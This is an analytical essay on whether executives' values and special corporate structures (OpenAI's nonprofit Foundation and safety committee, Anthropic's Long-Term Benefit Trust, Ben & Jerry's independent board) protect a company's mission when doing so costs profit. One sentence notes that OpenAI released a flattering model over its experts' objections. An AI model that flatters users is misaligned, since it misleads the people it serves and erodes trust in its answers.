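The usual defence of Twitter's leaders is that they had no choice. A commentary on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles, argues that Delaware law limits how far directors may favour stakeholders. The limit is tighter when a company is being sold, because Delaware's *Revlon* rule requires directors who have decided to sell to seek the best price for shareholders. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo reply that this duty did not bind Twitter's board until it decided to sell. Until then the board could refuse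 Musk, and it had adopted a "poison pill", a defence that lets a board block a hostile buyer. It could have made better severance pay a condition of any agreement, and no rival bidder was offering to pay as much without that condition.

The reply is convincing about severance pay, which would have cost little. It is less convincing about the company's values. No contract could have made Musk moderate content as the old leaders had, and turning down a 38% premium for that reason would have set the board against its shareholders. Hinks (2023), in *Threat to stakeholder governance from Twitter sale ‘overstated’*, reports that experts in several countries thought people were concluding too much from a single sale. Some of them argued that stakeholders will always come second while the law favours shareholders. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo, by contrast, regard the sale as representative of how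 leaders behave and a vivid example of the pattern in the two larger studies.

When Twitter was sold, its leaders did not use their freedom to protect the values they had advertised, but the new owner immediately used his to change the company. Leaders' values therefore seem not to matter if one looks only at the sale, but to matter enormously if one looks only at the following year.

### Whether a new leader changes a company

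To measure how much leaders matter, researchers have to separate their influence from the company's. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar did this in 2003 by following about 500 senior managers who moved between some 600 large American companies. If a company borrows more after a manager arrives, and the manager's previous company also borrowed unusually heavily, the manager seems to be the reason.

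After accounting for lasting differences between companies and for changes over time, Bertrand and Schoar found that the identity of the managers explained, on average, about four more percentage points of the variation in decisions on matters such as investment, debt and acquisitions. This effect is larger than it may sound, because most of the variation comes from lasting differences between companies, such as being a railway or a software developer, which no manager could easily change.

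However, a board that wants to expand hires someone known for expansion, and the company might have expanded under anyone it chose for that purpose. In 2013 Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce therefore studied companies whose chief executives had died, fallen ill or retired at a normal age, because the boards had not replaced them to get a new strategy. Company policies changed no more than usual after these departures but changed a lot when chief executives left for other reasons, which suggests that boards often decide on a new direction and then look for someone to carry it out.

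This criticism weakens the idea that a new leader brings a personal style to a company regardless of what its board wants. It does not show that leaders are interchangeable, because a board that loses a chief executive unexpectedly will usually look for someone similar. Neither study measured how companies treated their stakeholders.

### Managers with business degrees and fathers of daughters

In 2022, Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire compared wages at companies in the United States and Denmark before and after the companies appointed a manager with a business degree, using similar companies that made no such appointment as a control group. Within five years, wages were 6% lower than they would otherwise have been in the United States and 3% lower in Denmark. The share of the companies' income that went to workers fell by five percentage points in the United States and three in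 Denmark.

Sales, investment and employment at these companies rose no more than at other companies, so the managers seem to have moved money from workers to owners without making the business more productive. For an American employee earning $60,000, the difference in pay was about $3,600 a year.

A board that wants to hold down wages might choose a business graduate, just as one that wants to expand chooses an expansionist. To address this, Acemoglu and colleagues looked at appointments that followed a manager's retirement or death, and found similar effects. They also found that when foreign demand for a company's exports rose for reasons outside its control, managers without business degrees shared the extra profit with their workers, while those with business degrees did not. The two groups were equally good at raising sales.

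This is the strongest evidence that leaders' beliefs affect stakeholders, because it measures workers' pay rather than promises or ratings. It also shows that many companies can pay more than the market forces them to, since the more generous managers were not driving their companies out of business. It is harder to establish whether the beliefs come from business school, because people who care less about sharing profits may choose to study business. The Danish data suggest that the education itself has an effect, because some students seem to have chosen business because of role models rather than their own attitudes, and they later managed in the same way as other business graduates.

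In 2017, Henrik Cronqvist and Frank Yu compared large American companies whose chief executives had a daughter with those whose chief executives did not. Parents can't normally choose a child's sex, and earlier research had found that daughters make parents' political views somewhat more like women's. Companies whose chief executives had a daughter were rated about 9% higher for social responsibility than the median company. The difference was largest for diversity, but also appeared in employee relations and the environment.

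The design is clever, but it relies on a weak outcome measure. The ratings come from the same family as those in which Business Roundtable signatories scored above their peers, even though inspectors penalised the signatories more often. A higher rating could mean that a father of daughters runs a kinder company, or that his company publishes more about its diversity programmes. Parents with many children are also more likely to have at least one daughter, so having a daughter is not completely random. Cronqvist and Yu got similar results when they looked only at whether the first child was a girl, which avoids this problem.

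| Study | What differed between leaders | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Schoar | Identity of managers who moved | About four more points of variation explained | Boards choose managers to fit a strategy |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Business degree | Wages 6% lower in the US, 3% lower in Denmark | A degree is only a rough sign of someone's values |
| Cronqvist and Yu | Having a daughter | Social responsibility rating about 9% higher | Ratings may reflect disclosure |

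These results are compatible with the studies of company sales. If 95 of 100 leaders protected nobody when they sold a company, the typical leader's values would have no visible effect on the sale, but the same 100 leaders could still have differed by several per cent in what they paid their staff in earlier years. Leaders also have different incentives in the two situations. Sharing a good year's profits can bring a manager loyalty and a pleasant workplace, while protecting staff after a sale does little for a leader who is about to leave. Values seem to make the most difference where acting on them requires little personal sacrifice from the leader.

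### Advertised values and the values employees see

In a 2015 article, Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared two signs that might help outsiders recognise any leaders who treat people better than others do. One was the values that large American companies advertised on their websites. The other was what employees told the Great Place to Work Institute, a survey firm, about whether their managers were honest and acted in line with their words.

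About 70% of the companies advertised integrity as a value, so the claim did little to distinguish them. The values on a company's website had no association with its market value, as Raghunandan and Rajgopal also note. But companies whose employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical performed better.

This helps explain how leaders' values can matter even though their statements predict so little. Employees see whether a manager who talks about honesty also accepts bad news, and whether the company shares a good year's profits, while a website shows only what the company wants people to believe. Guiso and colleagues' evidence is still a correlation, and a company's success may lead its staff to think better of their managers. The evidence also concerns honesty rather than generosity, and an honest manager could openly put shareholders first.

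At AI companies, then, what employees say about their leaders should be more informative than a charter or a chief executive's essay. So far, most public evidence of this kind comes from people who chose to speak to a reporter, usually anonymously. An independent survey asking all staff whether management's actions match its words on safety would be cheap and would include satisfied employees as well as worried ones. Employees with valuable shares might rate management too favorably, but a fall in the score from one year to the next would still be a useful warning.

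### Companies that their founders control

Most of this research concerns companies whose shareholders can replace the leader. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and SpaceX's Elon Musk each control most of the votes at their companies, and Anthropic's seven co-founders together control just over half of the general vote at theirs. Founders in this position need not fear dismissal for spending money on stakeholders, though they usually own far more of the company than a hired executive does, so they pay more of the cost.

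Leaders probably matter more at such companies. In 2020 Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon published a study of Danish companies whose chief executives were in hospital. Because the executives returned afterwards, the companies' strategies and boards stayed the same. Profitability and investment fell during the absences, and the effect was larger at growing companies, at family-controlled companies, at companies with younger chief executives and in industries that depend on skilled people. AI companies fit most of this description, but the Danish companies were mostly small and private, which makes one person's absence easier to notice.

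The same study does not show whether stakeholders benefit. William Mullins and Antoinette Schoar surveyed about 800 chief executives in 22 emerging economies in 2016. Those at companies where the founder or the founder's family was closely involved felt more accountable to employees and banks, while hired executives at other companies were more likely to stress shareholder value. This is encouraging, but the survey measured what leaders say about themselves, and the Business Roundtable's experience is a reason not to rely on such statements.

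Control by a founder seems to strengthen the effect of the founder's values, whatever they are. The leaders of Meta, Twitter and Anthropic all had room to give up profit, but they used it differently or not at all. Zuckerberg could have accepted a large loss of advertising revenue to protect users from fraud without risking his job, yet Meta's staff worked under what their manager called "revenue guardrails". Musk gave up advertisers at Twitter because of his own views on speech, and also dismissed half the staff. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms when a more cautious board might have told a hired chief executive to sign.

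The criticism that boards choose leaders to suit a strategy applies less to AI companies, because their founders often choose the strategy, the early staff and many of the directors. But that also makes the founders' influence harder to measure. The main AI companies have rarely changed chief executives, and when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 he returned within a week, so nobody knows how differently the company would have behaved under someone else.

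A founder's values also guide a company only while the founder keeps them and stays in control. Guiso and colleagues found that listed companies were less able than private ones to sustain a reputation for integrity among their employees. Their comparison doesn't establish that listing was the cause. Founders with a majority of the votes may also resist any pressure from listing, but they can still retire, quarrel or change their minds. In Acemoglu and colleagues' study, the business graduates often took over from managers who had shared their companies' profits with workers for years.

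## Whether special corporate structures protect the mission when it costs money

Founders eventually leave, so some AI companies have tried to write their mission into a corporate structure that would bind their successors. OpenAI and Anthropic both raise money from investors but let people the investors did not choose overrule them. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls these people mission guardians. Their job gets harder when protecting the mission would cost investors a lot of money.

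### Nonprofit control and capped returns at OpenAI

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its directors chose their own successors. Donations soon fell short of what its plans required, so in 2019 OpenAI moved its business into a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. It later committed up to $13 billion in total and held 49% of the company.

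The new company capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. Someone who put in $10 million could get no more than $1 billion, and the nonprofit would keep anything above the cap. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and told them the mission took precedence over profit.

A cap that high limits investors' returns only if the company becomes enormously valuable. By late 2024 that had begun to seem plausible, and OpenAI announced a plan to remove the cap. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had reportedly made new funding depend on the cap's removal. In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the cap, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company.

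A simplified calculation shows what the nonprofit gave up. If *V* is the value of the company and *C* is the most that all the capped investors together could have received, the nonprofit would have had *V* − *C* under the old arrangement once *V* exceeded *C*. It now has 0.26 × *V*, which is less if *V* is more than about 1.35 × *C*. If the caps added up to $1 trillion and the company is worth $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit has $312 billion instead of $200 billion. If the company is worth $3 trillion, the nonprofit has $780 billion instead of $2 trillion. The nonprofit can get more shares if the company reaches a valuation target, which would narrow the gap. But it still loses most if AI makes OpenAI extremely valuable, which is the case the cap was meant for.

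### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. Brockman, the chairman, resigned in protest. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice. When OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die, one answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The director was probably right about the law, because the directors' only legal duty seems to have been to the mission.

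Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow him unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman, signed their letter. On 22 November the board gave in and Altman returned. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed.

People still disagree about why the directors acted.

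| Explanation | Evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Altman was selling products too fast to be safe | Press reports that some directors feared rapid commercialisation | The board never named an unsafe product |
| Altman misled the board | The board's own statement; directors reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards | The board gave no details at the time |
| Personal conflict | Altman reportedly clashed with a director, Helen Toner, over a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety | That quarrel was partly about safety too |

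Fried and Reiter think safety was at least part of the reason. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that independent reviewers instead blamed a breakdown in trust. The new board had commissioned their review, and OpenAI published only a summary of it. The two explanations overlap, because directors who cannot trust what their chief executive tells them cannot judge whether the company's models are safe.

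Whatever the cause, the directors had complete legal control of the company but could not make one decision last a week. A charter cannot stop people from leaving, and staff and a supplier with its own AI business were able to take the work elsewhere.

### OpenAI's safety committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI's first reorganisation plan, in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit as a large shareholder without control. OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had to approve the reorganisation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director and can remove any of them. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in a year if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree, but the Foundation picks the replacements.

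The company's charter goes further than the law on public benefit corporations requires. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, they balance the two in the usual way.

The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can order the company to add safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The attorneys general insisted that the committee's chair stay off the company's board, and Zico Kolter, who holds the position, sits only on the Foundation's. In September 2026 the Foundation also appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, who attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

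It is unclear whether the committee would use its power against a profitable model. Under OpenAI's safety policy, Altman or someone designated in his place first decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". As far as outsiders know, the committee has never stopped a release. They cannot tell whether this is because managers ignore the committee or because managers avoid proposing releases they expect it to refuse.

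The attorneys general could step in if the Foundation neglected its mission, but Fried and Reiter suspect that these officials may lack the will, means or political influence to do so effectively.

Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, tried to hold the company to its mission in court. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, claiming that they had broken its founding agreement. In May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long to sue, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's motives were mixed, because he had a rival AI company, but he could spend more on lawyers than any other donor. If even he could not get a court to answer the question, the public has to rely mainly on the two attorneys general.

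### Who elects Anthropic's directors

OpenAI has a body to protect its mission because it began as a charity, whereas Anthropic chose to create one. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that benefit corporation status gives directors the "legal latitude" to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public for doing so. Anthropic therefore created the trust and gave it a special share that lets it elect directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trust elected one of five directors at first and was to elect three as time passed or the company raised more money.

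Press accounts give different impressions of who is in charge of Anthropic now. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) gives the trust four of the seven board seats, while Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run the company indefinitely. According to the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the authorised directors, which means four of the seven. Zinner confirms that number from the final prospectus but adds that one of the four seats needs further approval, so the trust can be sure of getting its own choice for only three.

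| Seats | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now | Directors in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Holders of common shares | General vote, in which the founders have 50.1% | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| 1 | Investors with voting preferred shares | The same general vote | Yasmin Razavi, of the investment firm Spark Capital |
| 4 | The trust | The trust, though employees may decide one seat | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan; one vacancy |

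Before the listing, outside investors filled one board seat by themselves, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). They have since lost that seat. Going public usually gives shareholders more influence, but Anthropic used its listing to give them less. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders had never had extra votes before and wanted them partly as protection from outside shareholders. The prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, states that buyers of the ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, hold shares without general voting rights.

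The founders' majority also decides shareholder proposals and most other questions that go to a general vote. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, public shareholders will elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose, but by then the board will have three groups serving staggered three-year terms. A majority of shareholders would therefore need years to replace all three directors, and the trust would still elect most of the board.

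### How employees can overrule the trust

凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains that one of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trust wants to fill that seat, or to remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let employees decide by a vote.

If the trustees wanted to replace Dario Amodei after a quarrel over a dangerous model, they would need four votes on the board. They could choose three directors who agreed with them, but if the designated director disagreed, they would have to replace that person too. The nominating committee, which includes Amodei's sister Daniela, could then send the matter to the staff.

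OpenAI's employees overruled their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees would vote instead, which should be less chaotic. The rule could also protect the mission if the trustees strayed from it, and staff who fear an unsafe model might well side with the trust. But the rule gives the deciding vote in a serious conflict to people who could lose a lot of money if the trustees won.

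The trust has also let its board majority lapse. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could usually break a tie. The trust therefore lacked the majority on which its influence depends while Anthropic prepared to go public and strengthen its founders' control, though it could have restored that majority by filling a seat.

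Much depends on who the trustees are. They choose one another for one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. In October the trust had one vacancy and four members: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who leads a global health charity; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a task was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

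The trust gets advance warning of certain decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and could try to stop them through its directors. There is no public example of this, and the trustees did not publicly object when Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause development.

### Ben & Jerry's and guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can do too much to protect a mission. Investors cannot dismiss them, nobody can tie their pay to a goal as vague as the good of humanity, and they risk other people's money. They may therefore harm investors and set back their own mission at the same time, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". People who doubt that guardians will protect a mission usually have the opposite worry, that investors, founders and staff will wear them down until they do too little.

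Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to leave the brand's progressive social mission to a board of 11, nine of whom chose their own successors. Unilever kept control of money and operations and appointed the chief executive. The two sides argued in private for two decades. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a Vermont factory that the local economy depended on.

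In July 2021 the board decided that Ben & Jerry's should no longer be sold in the Israeli-occupied territories, and the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Israeli law did not let the licensee sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the territories. Several American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, and the licensee sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by replacing the expiring contract with permanent rights for the licensee to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

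Unilever later moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. In December 2025 Magnum imposed a term limit that removed the board's chair and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. Former directors have challenged these changes in court.

This is good evidence that guardians can misjudge how much power they have. The cost to investors is harder to establish. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion soon after the announcement, but the company published disappointing results in the same week. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses. The guardians also had some successes, since the factory stayed open and Unilever later agreed to buy Palestinian almonds.

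OpenAI is the second example. Fried and Reiter argue that the directors nearly wiped out its investors. They also argue that the company may have become less safe afterwards, because Altman stayed while Sutskever and Mira Murati, the technology chief, eventually left to found competitors. But Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway, and the investors lost little in the end because OpenAI's valuation later multiplied several times over. Whether the directors set back their own mission depends on what they were trying to do. If they mainly wanted a chief executive they could trust, they failed, but they did not necessarily make AI more dangerous.

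### The power to remove Anthropic's guardians

Fried and Reiter suggest that Anthropic may have avoided such a disaster because it had a "kill switch", their term for the power of a large enough majority of stockholders to dismiss the guardians. The kill switch limits the damage guardians can do to investors, but it also makes guardians more likely to do too little, because those who expect investors to remove them may give in first.

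Safety advocates had criticized the same provision earlier. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In October 2026, loops searched the company's charter and found no such stockholder power. The charter allowed the trust's special share to be converted into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. Loops concluded that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust's agreement, which was not public.

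It is unclear whether the investors' power survived the listing, and even if it did, they may no longer be able to use it. If the agreement counts votes as a general shareholder vote does, the public's 49.9% falls short of even a bare majority, let alone a large one, so nobody could dismiss the trustees without the founders. The agreement might instead count shares by ownership. The founders' extra votes would then not matter, and large holders such as Amazon and Google might have a say. Mowshowitz's reading is that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which suggests that the power now lies mostly inside the company.

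That would change what others can learn from Anthropic's experience. Fried and Reiter present Anthropic as a company whose investors can dismiss its guardians, but its founders may now be able to resist both groups.

### What three companies can show

By Fried and Reiter's count, only three companies have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. Things went badly wrong at the two where investors could not dismiss the guardians. Two failures are limited evidence, because even if such arrangements failed only half the time, there would be a one in four chance of both failing. Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted about 20 years before its open crisis. If a company had to deal with dangerous AI for 20 years, it might consider an arrangement that lasted that long a success.

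The companies also differ in ways that make general lessons risky. Ben & Jerry's guardians had limited powers over one small part of a conglomerate, while OpenAI's controlled the whole business. Selling ice cream in a disputed territory is a different kind of decision from releasing a dangerous AI model, so guardians who go too far on the first may still be worth having for the second.

Fried and Reiter exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk, two well-known companies that seem to show that guardians and investors can coexist, because the charities that control them need the companies' profits to pay for their work. A trust that supports a school controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation that funds medical research and other causes controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. The distinction is sensible because Hershey's trustees want the company to sell more chocolate, whereas OpenAI's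 guardians may one day have to stop the sale of a product.

Fried and Reiter do not expect OpenAI's guardians to act soon as the board did in 2023. The current directors presumably got their seats because people expected them to behave differently. Rivals have caught up, so stopping a project at OpenAI would do less good, and its engineers could take the project elsewhere. The Foundation also has more to give away when the company prospers. Fried and Reiter therefore think the guardians may well be tempted to do too little in the short run, as the usual critics expect.

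They also apply the argument from competition to guardians, who benefit the public little if other companies pick up the profitable projects they reject.

### Whether different structures lead to different conduct

Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic all say that they want AI to benefit humanity, but they have different legal structures. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the three companies to test whether structure makes a difference. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, wrote the study for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry. It sets out how the law binds each company, examines what the companies have done, and considers how others could enforce their missions. The study compares the other two companies with Alphabet, which is an ordinary corporation. OpenAI also allows a comparison over time,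 because it has been a nonprofit, a company with capped returns and a public benefit corporation.

Lévesque concludes that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest" and, like Tallarita, attributes this to the need for capital.

Anthropic put its federal business at risk by refusing the Pentagon's terms over two principles, while Alphabet's Google dropped its own promise not to build AI for weapons. This contrast doesn't establish that corporate structure matters, because Anthropic's founders both designed the company's structure and made the decision. They might have refused the Pentagon as the heads of an ordinary corporation, and nothing public suggests that the trust pressed them to refuse.

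OpenAI's history is a better test, because Altman has been in charge almost throughout. In April 2025, while the nonprofit still had full control and the profit cap was still in place, OpenAI released the flattering HH model over its own experts' objections. It became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 and announced advertising in ChatGPT three months later, but it also paused training twice under this more commercial structure. If stronger legal protection for the mission made OpenAI more careful, it should have been more cautious before the change than after it, and the record shows no such pattern. However, its models were far more dangerous by 2026, which gave it more reason to be careful and could have hidden any effect of the change in structure.

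Three companies are too few for any study to separate the effects of structure from those of leaders, products and timing. Lévesque's conclusion is better supported when limited to the largest decisions, because none of the three structures has yet made a company give up building a more powerful model for long.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had spent years negotiating for more legal independence, partly because DeepMind's leaders did not think one company should control such powerful technology, and that Google had refused. A company that owns a laboratory outright has little reason to appoint people who could overrule its decisions.

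### Legal cover for willing leaders

A structure that cannot force leaders to protect the mission might still help those who want to. Fried and Reiter note that managers of ordinary companies can get away with giving up profit for the public good if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional. In a public benefit corporation, they can do it openly, repeatedly and on a large scale. OpenAI's charter goes further, freeing directors from "any liability whatsoever" for putting the mission first on safety and security.

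Directors who must present every delay as good for shareholders may start to believe that they can delay only when delaying is profitable. In a benefit corporation, directors and staff can argue that a model is too dangerous without having to invent a business case.

This defence is plausible, but no AI company has made a sacrifice large enough to test it. An ordinary corporation could also have refused the Pentagon's terms, or paused training after a cyberattack, to protect its reputation. The studies of company sales are also discouraging, since almost no leaders used their legal permission to protect employees.

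Leaders who do not want such permission can sometimes give it up, as xAI did after 13 months as a benefit corporation. Musk controlled the company and did not need any guardians' consent. The change probably made little difference to how xAI treated the public, who could never have enforced its benefit status.

OpenAI's managers could not do the same on their own, because the Foundation can veto any change to the company's stated public benefit. This power is modest, but the Foundation can use it without running the company, understanding its models or winning over its staff. By contrast, when OpenAI's directors tried to replace a popular chief executive over a weekend in 2023, they needed the cooperation of nearly everyone at the company.
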